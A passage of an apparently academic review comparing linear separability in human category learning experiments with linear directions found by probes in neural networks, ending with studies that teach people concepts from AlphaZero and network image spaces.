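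Wattenmaker took the results as evidence of a general difference between the two domains. In each of the two conference experiments, every social category produced more Summation sorts than any object category. But the categories within a domain also differed a good deal. "Valuable" produced 67% Summation sorts and "fragile" only 17%, while rock concerts and poetry readings produced 29%. The comparison between experiments is rough, but it suggests that people add features when they can see each one as more or less of the same thing, such as value, and that a social subject is only one way to make this happen.

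### Learning about people and animals

Because a sorting task shows which grouping people prefer rather than which they find easy to learn, Wattenmaker and Schwertz ran a seventh experiment in which 152 students learned categories with feedback. The social items were people with active or passive traits, such as "talkative" and "thoughtful". The object items were animals with features typical of predators or prey, such as "muscular" and "armored". Each student learned one of two category structures.

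| Structure | One category | Other category |
|---|---|---|
| LS | 1110, 1011, 1101, 0111 | 0001, 1100, 0110, 1010 |
| NLS | 1000, 1010, 1111, 0111 | 0001, 0100, 1011, 0000 |

In the LS structure, every item in one category has at least three 1s and every item in the other has at most two. The NLS structure has no such rule, because 1000 + 0111 and 1011 + 0100 both equal 1111, although the first pair belongs to one category and the second pair to the other. Training stopped after two blocks without an error or after 16 blocks. Someone who guessed throughout would make about 64 errors. The averages were much lower:

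| | Social features | Object features |
|---|---|---|
| LS errors | 16.24 | 30.79 |
| NLS errors | 28.70 | 24.03 |

The LS structure was easier with people and the NLS structure was easier with animals, a significant interaction (p < 0.001). The social features roughly halved the errors on the LS structure but slightly increased those on the NLS structure, a difference at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). This result can't be explained just by social features being easier to remember, because that would have helped with both structures.

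Comparing the two structures with each other is less informative, because Wattenmaker and Schwertz did not match them on similarity. The NLS categories were more coherent. Their structure ratio, by the additive count used earlier, is 74/56, or about 1.32, compared with 74/60, or about 1.23, for the LS categories. The gap is wider if similarities multiply, as they do in the context model. With s = 0.3, that model predicts average accuracy of 0.77 for the NLS structure and 0.69 for the LS structure. Similarity alone could therefore explain why the NLS structure was easier with animals.

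The interaction is better evidence because it compares each structure with itself. The 16.24 and 30.79 errors come from the same eight items in the same two categories, so the items' overlap in features cannot account for the difference. LS learners made 12.46 fewer errors than NLS learners with people and 6.76 more with animals. If greater coherence reduces NLS learners' errors by the same number in both conditions, subtracting one difference from the other removes its effect and leaves a difference of about 19 errors that depends on the meaning of the features.

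This reasoning assumes that coherence matters as much with people as with animals. Wattenmaker and Schwertz suggest that overall similarity may be more noticeable with objects. If so, part of the swing could come from participants relying more or less on similarity. The swing would still show that the meaning of the features changes how participants combine them, but it would be less clear that separability was responsible.

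The LS advantage with social features is harder to explain away, because the difference in coherence worked against it. With four equal groups, the 12.46 errors amount to more than four standard errors based on the reported variance, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the features were two-valued, the result counts against the idea, suggested by Rosedahl and Ashby's review, that an LS advantage appears only when dimensions are continuous. The house-painter task without the hint is another exception to that idea.

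Participants who kept counting 1s would also have had trouble with the NLS structure, because counting sorts at most six of its eight items correctly. Someone who counted for all 16 blocks would make at least 32 errors, and the social NLS group averaged 28.70. That average is only weak evidence that many of them never stopped counting, because it combines people who learned the categories with people who did not.

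### Causes and effects

In all these experiments, participants already knew something about the particular features. Waldmann and colleagues tested whether more abstract knowledge would have the same effect. They invented situations that nobody could have encountered before and varied only what caused what. They used Types IV and II again, with three features that could be high (H) or low (L).

| Structure | "Yes" items | "No" items |
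|---|---|---|
| LS (Type IV) | HHH, HHL, HLH, LHH | LLL, LLH, LHL, HLL |
| NLS (Type II) | HHH, HLH, LHL, LLL | HHL, HLL, LHH, LLH |

In the NLS structure, an item is a "yes" if its first and third features agree. The second is irrelevant.

Suppose the features are possible causes of a single effect. The simplest assumption is that each cause contributes something:

E = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + U,

where E is the strength of the effect, C₁ to C₃ are the strengths of the causes and U is random error. If an item counts as a "yes" when E is large enough, this is the linear rule w·x > t with some noise. People who think in terms of a common effect should therefore expect an LS structure.

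The features may instead be effects of one hidden cause, C, each with its own equation, such as E₁ = w₁C + U. If C varies in strength, a strong cause tends to make all the features high and a weak one to make them all low. If "yes" means that C is present at any strength, both HHH and LLL should be "yes" items. The features are then correlated within the category, although none affects another. The NLS structure fits this expectation better because it puts HHH and LLL in the same category.

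Waldmann and Holyoak (1990), in *Can Causal Induction Be Reduced to Associative Learning*, first reported an experiment with these two kinds of story. Students read about people who differed in weight, pallor and perspiration. One version described these as symptoms of a virus, and the other as possible causes of an emotional response in anyone who saw the person. In the emotional-response version, the LS structure was much easier than the non-LS structure, with 17.4 errors against 44.3. In the virus version, the two were about equally hard, with 30.9 and 29.3 errors. Waldmann and colleagues suggest that students could read the virus story as meaning either that only the "yes" patients had the virus or that everybody had it but the "yes" patients had a stronger form.

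Their later experiments removed most of this ambiguity. Experiment 3 was about moon stones that varied in color, spots and texture. In the common-cause story, a substance inside some stones had changed their appearance. In the common-effect story, the appearance of some stones made squirrels' pupils dilate.

Experiment 4 used the same topic for both stories, so that a difference in topic could not explain the results. Forty students saw drawings of a stone from Venus with three colored iron bars around it. Each bar had either an end (H) or a side (L) towards the stone. In the common-cause story, some stones were magnets that could turn the bars. Strong magnets turned the ends towards the stone, and weak ones turned the sides towards it. In the common-effect story, the bars gave off waves that could magnetize the stone, and a bar's position determined whether its waves were strong or weak.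 In both stories, students had to say whether the stone was a magnet, and the drawings and correct answers were the same.

In Experiment 5, Waldmann and colleagues used the common-cause story again, but told the students that all the stones were magnets and asked them to say "yes" only to the strong ones. The cause now had one strength in each category, so each high feature was separate evidence for "yes", which suits the LS structure. One group learned in advance which position of the bars indicated a strong magnet, and another did not.

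| Experiment and story | Average LS errors | Average NLS errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, common cause | 32.95 | 18.80 |
| 3, common effect | 28.05 | 41.90 |
| 4, common cause, magnet or not | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| 4, common effect, magnet or not | 7.5 | 34.9 |
| 5, common cause, strong or not, positions explained | 2.6 | 43.8 |
| 5, common cause, strong or not, positions not explained | 7.4 | 40.0 |

In Experiment 3, which had 80 students, both differences between the structures were significant. In Experiment 4, the interaction between story and structure was significant, as was the LS advantage in the common-effect story. The NLS advantage in the common-cause story was not significant (p < 0.20), though it was almost as large as in Experiment 3. Each group had only ten people, and in the common-cause story four LS learners and two NLS learners never reached the criterion.

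Errors on individual items show that the stories produced the intended expectations. With the common-cause story in Experiment 4, NLS learners averaged only 0.1 errors on each of HHH and LLL, the items that a strong and a weak magnet would produce. LS learners, for whom LLL was a "no", averaged 5.0 errors on it, more than on any other item. With the common-effect story, where nothing suggests that LLL should be a "yes", LS learners averaged 0.5 errors on it.

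The story gave away the answers for HHH and LLL, but these two items don't account for the whole result. On the other six NLS items, the common-cause group averaged 16.0 errors in total and the common-effect group 30.2. Giving away answers is a more serious problem in Experiment 5. Students who knew that the ends of the bars pointed towards strong magnets hardly had to learn anything in the LS task, and made only 2.6 errors. The group that had to discover the meaning of the positions made 7.4, which is still very few.

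The learning curves also suggest that people did not start with the right answers. In Experiments 1, 3 and 4, the NLS structure produced more errors than the LS structure in the first block, whichever story people had read. In the common-cause groups, the order reversed after a few blocks, or by the second block in Experiment 4. The story seems to have given people a general idea of what to look for, but they still had to learn which two features went together.

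Waldmann and colleagues argue that these results are a problem for every model that simply associates cues with responses. The cues and the correct responses were the same in both stories, so ALCOVE, a prototype model or a network trained by backpropagation would learn at the same speed in each. Giving the relation between features more initial weight for a common-cause story would explain the results only if the model also had a mechanism for selecting those weights based on the story, and the models described earlier have none.

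The causal account also suggests a different explanation for Wattenmaker's results. In two other experiments, Wattenmaker used social categories with arbitrary features and found no LS advantage. If thinking about people were enough to make learners add up features, these categories should have shown the advantage too. Waldmann and colleagues conclude that specific knowledge about traits produced the earlier advantage. Their results with magnets support this view, since changing the story reversed the order of difficulty even though the subject was still magnets.

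### Predicting a missing feature

The learner's task can also affect which category structures are easier to learn. In the usual task, classification learning, people see an item and predict its category. In inference learning, they see the category label and all the features except one, and predict the missing feature. For example, someone might see an unfamiliar bird and have to say whether it flies. Yamauchi, Love and Markman (2002) compared the two tasks. Love (2003) summarizes their finding as showing that inference learning is better suited to linear category structures and classification learning to nonlinear ones.

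Types IV and II illustrate why this might happen. In Type IV, three of the four "yes" items are high on any given feature. A learner who always answers "high" for a "yes" item is right 75% of the time, and using the other two features cannot improve on this, so inference requires only knowing which values are typical. In Type II, half the "yes" items are high on each feature, so neither value is typical and the label alone does not help. A learner who has noticed that the first and third features of "yes" items agree can predict either one perfectly from the other, but can only guess the second.

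In *Modeling Classification and Inference Learning*, Love, Markman and Yamauchi (2000) concluded from such data that the two tasks lead people to form different representations. They reported that SUSTAIN, the clustering model described earlier, could reproduce both kinds of learning by forming different representations for each, and that other models did less well.

Inference learning may not favor LS categories in every structure. In the six-item structures from 1981, answering with the typical value is right two-thirds of the time in both the LS and the NLS version, but only the NLS version has pairs of digits that determine each other within a category. Testing inference learners on both versions could help show what they attend to. They should do equally well on both if they rely on typical values, but better on the NLS version if they notice these pairs.

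### Adding features or relating them

The hints, the social features, the causal stories and the inference task all affect whether a learner treats features as separate pieces of evidence or looks at how they fit together. Adding up the evidence works for LS structures, while relating the features to each other works for NLS structures such as XOR. Wattenmaker and Schwertz proposed this explanation for their own results, and it also fits the other results well. It has some independent support, because participants in the sorting tasks described the two strategies themselves and the errors on HHH and LLL match what the causal stories implied.

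The explanation needs such support because it can easily become circular: whenever an LS structure turns out to be easy, one can say that people must have been adding. Wattenmaker and Schwertz's seventh experiment is open to this criticism because it reports total errors, not what individuals did. Its results also fit a simpler account. Students may have treated features as separate evidence in every condition, but started with better guesses about the weights when the features were familiar traits. Those guesses would help with the LS structure and mislead people about NLS items such as 1000 and 1011. This account fits less well with the results for the house painters and the common-cause stories, where knowledge made an NLS structure the easier one.

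People seem to look for some relations more than others. In a 1987 study that Waldmann and colleagues describe, people who sorted patients into groups were more likely to use a correlation between dizziness and earache than one between a sore throat and a skin rash. They had some idea why the first pair might go together, but not the second. This suggests that when a category has far too many pairs of features to check, people may be able to learn an NLS structure only if they already have a reason to consider the right pair.

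Learners also need a reason to add features together. Waldmann and colleagues point out that arbitrary features, such as being square or circular, are poor candidates for adding. Two symptoms could add up to a stronger case for a disease, but it is much less clear what "square" and "black" could add up to. This may explain why many experiments with geometric shapes found no LS advantage. It also fits Levering and colleagues' finding that people who had mastered the LS structure did no better than chance on 000 and 111. Researchers could test this explanation by teaching the same six-item LS structure with features that all point towards one familiar property, such as danger, and then showing people the two missing items.

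## How separability depends on the space in which it is measured

In the experiments so far, researchers classified a category as LS or NLS by the features they used to build the items. Learners may use other features, such as the symmetry that probably helped students with Bossens and Op de Beeck's nonlinear task. Whether a category is separable therefore depends on the space, meaning the choice of what to measure about each item. A concept that is LS in a network's activation space may not be LS in the features people notice.

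### Adding a coordinate to exclusive-or

XOR, as noted earlier, becomes LS with the product of its two features as a third coordinate.

| Item | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | Member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, every item falls on the correct side. Geometrically, the new coordinate lifts 11 off the plane and leaves the other three items where they were. The midpoint of 10 and 01 is now (½, ½, 0) and the midpoint of 00 and 11 is (½, ½, ½), so the hulls no longer cross. The third coordinate adds no information about the items, because it can be calculated from the two features, but it supplies a product that no weighted sum of those features can express.

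A change of scale can have the same effect. Suppose a category contains every rectangle with an area above 12. It is NLS in terms of width and height, because rectangles of 1 by 10 and 10 by 1 are both too small, but the rectangle halfway between them, 5.5 by 5.5, has an area of 30.25. On logarithmic scales it is LS, because the area exceeds 12 exactly when log(width) + log(height) exceeds log(12). An experimenter who calls this category NLS is assuming that perceived length increases roughly linearly with physical length.

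Other changes, such as rotating a space or stretching it in one direction, do not affect separability, because flat boundaries stay flat. But stretching changes which items are close together. Suppose category A occupies the two left-hand corners of a square and category B the two right-hand corners. If the square is stretched to ten times its height, a vertical line still separates the categories, but each item's nearest neighbour now belongs to the other category. Rosedahl and Ashby's lengthened categories, which were harder to learn despite their straight boundary, are a milder case.

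### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

Extra coordinates make more categories separable, and in 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many. Take N points in d dimensions and suppose they are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on a plane either. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points A or B. The number of labellings that a weighted sum and a threshold can reproduce is

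L(N, d) = 2 × [1 + C(N − 1, 1) + C(N − 1, 2) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, and for the four XOR items the two missing ones are XOR and its complement. With the product as a third coordinate, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

When N is at most d + 1, the formula counts all 2ᴺ labellings as separable. A boundary in a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight for each dimension and a threshold. Requiring each of 1,000 points to score exactly 1 above or 1 below the threshold imposes only 1,000 equations, which can be solved for any labelling if the points are in general position. Someone could label 1,000 sentences by tossing a coin and then find weights that reproduce every toss. Half of all labellings are still separable at 8,194 points,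 but at 9,000 points the share is below one in a million billion.

Some language models have activation spaces of this size, so when a probe perfectly sorts the examples it was fitted to, the separation may be due to chance. The probe also has to succeed on inputs held out from the fitting, where a probe fitted to coin-toss labels will be right about half the time. Real activations often lie in far fewer dimensions than the space has, which makes separability by chance less likely, but researchers still have to check for it, for instance by fitting the same probe to shuffled labels.

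*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example of a probe with too much freedom. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe with access to all 4,096 coordinates reached its ceiling at every layer, so its results did not show where the information mattered. A probe confined to one axis, which the researchers had fixed in advance, picked out a broad region of early layers. That region included layer 5, where changing the activations along the axis had the largest effect, but the probe could not single out that layer.

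### Everyday categories in a similarity space

The same arithmetic limits any attempt to find out whether everyday categories are LS, because with enough dimensions all of them will be. In 2004, three psychologists in Belgium and Britain tested 13 pairs of related categories. Eight were pairs of living things, such as fish and mammals, and five were pairs of artefacts, such as kitchen utensils and tableware. The psychologists built the space from people's own descriptions:

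1. Participants listed the members of each category and its features.
2. Other participants filled in a large table, marking which features applied to which items.
3. The researchers correlated the items' rows in the table, so that two items with much the same features counted as similar.
4. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling placed the items in spaces of two, three, four and five dimensions, with similar items close together.

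They then looked for the flat boundary that best divided each pair. Seven of the eight pairs of living things were LS in every space, even with only two dimensions, and the eighth, fruits and vegetables, was LS only with five. None of the five artefact pairs was LS in any space, although in five dimensions the best boundary sorted at least 95% of the items correctly for every pair except kitchen utensils and tableware. In two dimensions, the best boundary for that pair sorted 73% of the items correctly, compared with 57% for putting everything in the larger category. Knives and corkscrews, which participants had listed mainly as tableware, fell among the kitchen utensils in all four spaces.

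That experiment assigned each item to the category under which people had listed it most often. In a second experiment, 11 people chose between the two categories for every item. Assigning items by majority choice gave nearly the same results, except that vehicles and construction machines became linearly separable in four and five dimensions.

Five dimensions are too few for chance to explain these results. Toiletries and sewing gear had 65 items in total, and by Cover's formula a flat boundary in five dimensions can produce fewer than one in a trillion of the possible ways to divide them into two groups, but in 64 dimensions it could produce all of them. The psychologists checked this by simulation, using 225 random divisions for each of 11 pairs of categories. The best boundary always did worse on the random divisions than on the real categories.

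The choice of features is a more serious concern. They came from people describing the categories under test, and people asked about fish are likely to mention whatever sets fish apart. This favours separability for both living things and artefacts, so it can't easily explain why the artefacts did worse. In 1999, Barbara Malt and four colleagues had found a similar result with photographs of containers. Containers that shared a name, such as "bottle" or "jar", were not linearly separable in a two-dimensional similarity space. Speakers of different languages also differed far more in how they named the containers than in which ones they found similar.

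People have little trouble understanding the category "tableware", so the artefact results suggest that people can acquire and use categories that are not linearly separable in a reasonable similarity space. The results don't show how easily people learn such categories, since people have years to learn which objects belong in them.

### Neurons that make an inseparable problem separable

Brain activity also forms a space, with one coordinate for each neuron. In *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analyzed recordings of 93 neurons in V2, an early visual area, from two macaques. The monkeys watched dots moving in opposite directions in the two halves of a disc, which creates the illusion of a tilted line between the halves. They reported whether the line tilted left or right, and were correct more than 90% of the time when the motion was clearest.

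The eight stimuli differed in three two-valued properties. The dots moved horizontally or vertically, outwards or inwards, and in a clockwise-like or anticlockwise-like arrangement. If each property is suitably coded as 0 or 1, the line tilts to the right when an odd number of the three digits are 1. This is the structure of Type VI in the 1961 study, the hardest of the six types for people. The tilt is therefore NLS in terms of the three properties, but a linear classifier could decode it from the neurons about as accurately as it could decode the properties themselves.

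Ma and colleagues explain this with products, as in the re-coded XOR. If each property is +1 or −1, the product of two properties shows whether they agree, and the product of all three gives the tilt. The three properties, three products of pairs and one triple product make seven coordinates. The researchers found a direction in the neural activity for each coordinate, with the seven directions roughly at right angles to one another. The directions also emerged in an order that fitted the explanation, with the properties becoming readable about 51 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, the products of pairs at 65 and the tilt at 87.

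There are 256 ways to divide eight stimuli into two groups. In the three original dimensions, 104 of them are linearly separable. Cover's formula gives 128 for eight points in general position, but these stimuli are the corners of a cube, and having four points on each face reduces the count. In seven dimensions, all 256 are linearly separable. When Ma and colleagues simulated neurons that each responded to a single property, a linear classifier could make only the same 104 divisions, however many neurons they added. With the real neurons, it could make all 256 once the sample exceeded 81 neurons.

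If every division is LS in V2, separability there cannot explain why people find some divisions harder than others. A perceptron that relied on all seven coordinates equally would find the one-feature Type I as hard as Type VI. With the coordinates coded as +1 and −1, and an eighth that is always 1, any two stimuli agree on four coordinates and differ on four, so they are at right angles. When the perceptron changes its weights for one stimulus, its scores for the others therefore stay the same. It would in effect learn the items by rote, making at most eight mistakes on any division, one for each stimulus. People find Type I much easier than Type VI, so they must give some coordinates more weight than others.

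Learning can also change how similar stimuli are to one another in a space where the categories were already LS. In *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and colleagues (2023) simulated a circuit that learned to sort 20 stimuli into two categories. The input patterns were at right angles to one another, so every possible division was LS before learning. As the circuit learned, its neurons came to respond more similarly to stimuli in the same category than to stimuli in different categories.

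### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers use the phrase for several claims, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors that point the same way.
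- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They proved that the three are connected in a language model's final layer, and tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up much more closely than the differences between random pairs. The direction from French to Spanish also worked as a probe for telling French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the direction from male to female did not. Adding enough of the male-to-female vector changed the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen".

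Many concepts have no natural opposite, so *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the account to features such as whether the output is about an animal. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, challenges both papers' claims about concepts that lie at right angles to each other. The objection resembles the warning from Cover's formula, because even randomly chosen vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

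*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that 612 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can reply that any nonlinear feature is not one of those they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, concept and data.

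One of their examples shows how much the definition of the concept matters. Researchers trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and then fitted probes to identify the stones on the board. Probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99%. XOR can explain the gap, because a stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or yours and white is to move. Colour is therefore the complement of an XOR of ownership and turn, so a space with a linear direction for ownership need not have one for colour.

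### Concepts that need more than one dimension

The best-known exceptions to the strong version are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that take up several dimensions and cannot be broken down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude would not qualify if they vary independently, because they are then two separate features. A set of features would not qualify either if only one of them is ever active at a time. The days of the week do qualify. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for days lie in calendar order around a circle, and so do the activations for months. The researchers' interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B support the view that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

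Linear probes can still work on a circular feature. Engels and colleagues point out that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace, though that subspace has a few dimensions rather than one. On a ring of seven points, a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest, so "Saturday" and "weekend" are LS in the plane of the circle, but "Monday, Wednesday and Friday" is not. By Cover's formula, 44 of the 128 possible groups of days are LS there. However, no single direction can put the days in order, because the order has no beginning or end.

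Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, instead found seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps, the output of Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but times of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much. Moving along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while moving in a direction off the ring changed it by an hour or two.

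These results matter for teaching a concept by showing people steps along a path in activation space. The midpoint between two activations may not correspond to anything the network would produce from a real input, whereas the midpoint between two striped discs in an experiment is another disc that people can look at.

### What a probe can read and what the network uses

Suppose a network stores a concept twice, once in a coordinate that affects its output and once in a coordinate that nothing later in the network uses. A probe that uses only the second copy can be perfectly accurate, even on held-out inputs, although changing that copy has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a concept is readable, which concerns the formation of a representation, from the claim that it affects the output, which concerns the representation's use. Probes provide evidence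 about formation, but to show use, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three claims about a feature. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new examples similar to those it was fitted to. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers transform the inputs. This test is harder because the probe may have relied on something that merely accompanied the feature in the original examples. Steerability also requires that the model use the feature to choose its actions.

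Experiments have found that how easily a probe can read information from a model's activations does not always match whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the activations for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations for the same patches, but those activations no longer influenced the answer.

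*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined truth as a concept in a language model. The researchers broke the model's activations down into many features and removed some to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Removing features chosen partly for how active they were flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with a truth probe.

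The fitting method can also make a probe find a misleading direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary least-squares probes with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The ordinary probes predicted the target but found directions that failed when the researchers intervened on them, even in a small model for which they had every possible input. The ridge directions were close to those found by a method that searches by intervening. Two equally accurate probes may therefore find different directions for the same concept.

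A network may also use a concept that a linear probe detects poorly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations are the sum of one vector for each feature present, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. If a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, the vectors overlap, and recovering a feature with a weighted sum is harder than with a nonlinear method.

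### From laboratory results to network directions

Finding a linear direction for an unfamiliar concept in a network doesn't show that people will find the concept easy to learn. That inference assumes that a category that is LS in the network's space is also LS in the space people use, and that people learn LS categories more easily. The first assumption fails whenever the network's space includes a coordinate that people don't notice, such as the product in XOR. Experiments with small matched categories count against the second, because people learned the LS structure no faster than the NLS one, and sometimes more slowly.

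Linear separability's failure to predict which categories people learn easily doesn't mean that linear directions in a network's activation space are hard for people to learn. The items in the laboratory experiments varied in properties that people can perceive, whereas a network's training determines the coordinates of its activation space. A linear direction in that space might match something people see at a glance, like the tilt of the line between the moving dots, or it might divide inputs in a way that looks arbitrary to them. The experiments don't show which is more common, because none of them used an activation space.

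To predict whether people will find a category easy or hard to learn, the researcher also needs to assume that people find the inputs the network places close together similar, at least among the items they will learn from. Similarity within and between categories accounts for much of the difficulty people have, as in Rosedahl and Ashby's experiment. Under this assumption, a researcher could measure distances between activations and feed them into a model such as ALCOVE. The prediction would then come from the distances, and the existence of a linear direction would add little to it.

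Park and colleagues show that a language model's training objective does not single out one correct set of distances and angles in its vector spaces. The model chooses its next word by multiplying a vector for the context with a vector for each word, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. Multiplying one coordinate by ten in every word vector and dividing it by ten in every context vector changes the distances between words but leaves all the model's predictions the same. Any such change also preserves linear separability. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of versions that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. A version that treats stretched copies of a space as equivalent has no implications for learning that depends on distance.

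Shared similarity would not make every readable concept easy to learn, either. Suppose the activations for each of two categories vary independently in all 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, and the category averages are 4 units apart. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 98% of inputs correctly. But two inputs from the same category are typically 90.5 units apart, and two from different categories 90.6, so a learner who went by overall similarity would hardly notice the two categories. They would need to attend to one direction and ignore all the others. Rosedahl and Ashby found, using rotated categories, that people are much better at this when the direction matches a dimension they already perceive.

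The premise is plausible for some subjects, since networks learn from text and images that people made. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that language models' representations of colours reflect how people perceive colours. But a match for colours is weak evidence of a match for deception or for a pattern in chess positions, and people and the network may differ on the items people would learn from.

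Linear directions that people readily understand, such as sentiment or gender, are also weak evidence that linearity makes concepts easy to learn. Researchers usually find such directions in a network by fitting probes to examples that people have labelled, so people already knew the concepts. Testing whether linearity helps requires comparing how easily people learn unfamiliar concepts with and without a linear direction.

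## Tests with people of concepts taken from networks

A few studies have tested people on concepts or features defined in a network's activation space. The study that comes closest to teaching an unfamiliar concept had only four participants, all among the world's strongest chess players.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game without human examples. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept is a linear direction in one of the network's layers, and they found candidates in four steps:

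1. For a chess position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero rated highest and several worse ones from the same search.
2. They recorded the network's activations h after each move.
3. They looked for vectors v for which v·h is at least as high on the best continuation as on the worse ones, move by move. (For concepts that the best continuation avoids, they reversed the inequality.)
4. Among these vectors, they chose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

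The third step is easy to satisfy because one of the two layers they searched has 16,384 dimensions, while comparing a 20-move continuation with 15 worse ones gives at most 300 inequalities. Some vector will nearly always meet them, so a candidate may apply only to the position it came from.

The researchers removed such candidates with two filters, one for teachability and one for novelty. To test teachability, they collected other positions in which the vector met the same inequalities, to use as puzzles. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the best moves, trained it on some of a concept's puzzles and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter kept only vectors that the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remainder.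 Fewer than one candidate in fifty passed both filters, so the concepts that reached the grandmasters were not typical of linear directions in the network.

Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

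| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but a rise from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is about 9 points.) Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

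Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The changes are whole numbers, with eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. A sign test, which compares only the number of rises and falls, gives p = 0.11.

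Even if the gain is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved after studying AlphaZero's moves in other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, although they think that players at this level already do so.

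The experiments with earlier versions of AlphaZero did include a control. Versions trained on a concept's puzzles improved more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on tests of random positions, so at least part of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The same could be true of the grandmasters. A better design, with no more players, would have each grandmaster study two concepts and take a test on four. Their gains on the two unstudied concepts would show how much of the improvement was general.

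The study provides little evidence about linear separability. The researchers searched only for linear directions, so they could not compare the teachability of these with that of other concepts. The puzzles for a concept also do not generally form an LS category, even though a single direction defines the concept. A position qualifies only if the best continuation scores at least as high as the worse ones at every move. Suppose there are only two moves to compare. A position fails if the best continuation leads by 9 on the first move and trails by 1 on the second, and it also fails if the two scores are swapped. The average of these two cases is a lead of 4 on both moves, which qualifies. No weighted sum of the leads can therefore separate the positions that qualify from those that do not.

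### Photographs in network spaces

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) compared linear and nonlinear category boundaries in network spaces, using categories that people already knew. Their 2,570 participants sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, giving 511,400 judgments. The researchers represented each photograph in five ways. Two of these, raw pixels and a hand-designed description of local edges, did not involve a network. The other three used activations from AlexNet and DenseNet, which had learned to classify photographs from labels, and from BiGAN, which had learned without labels.

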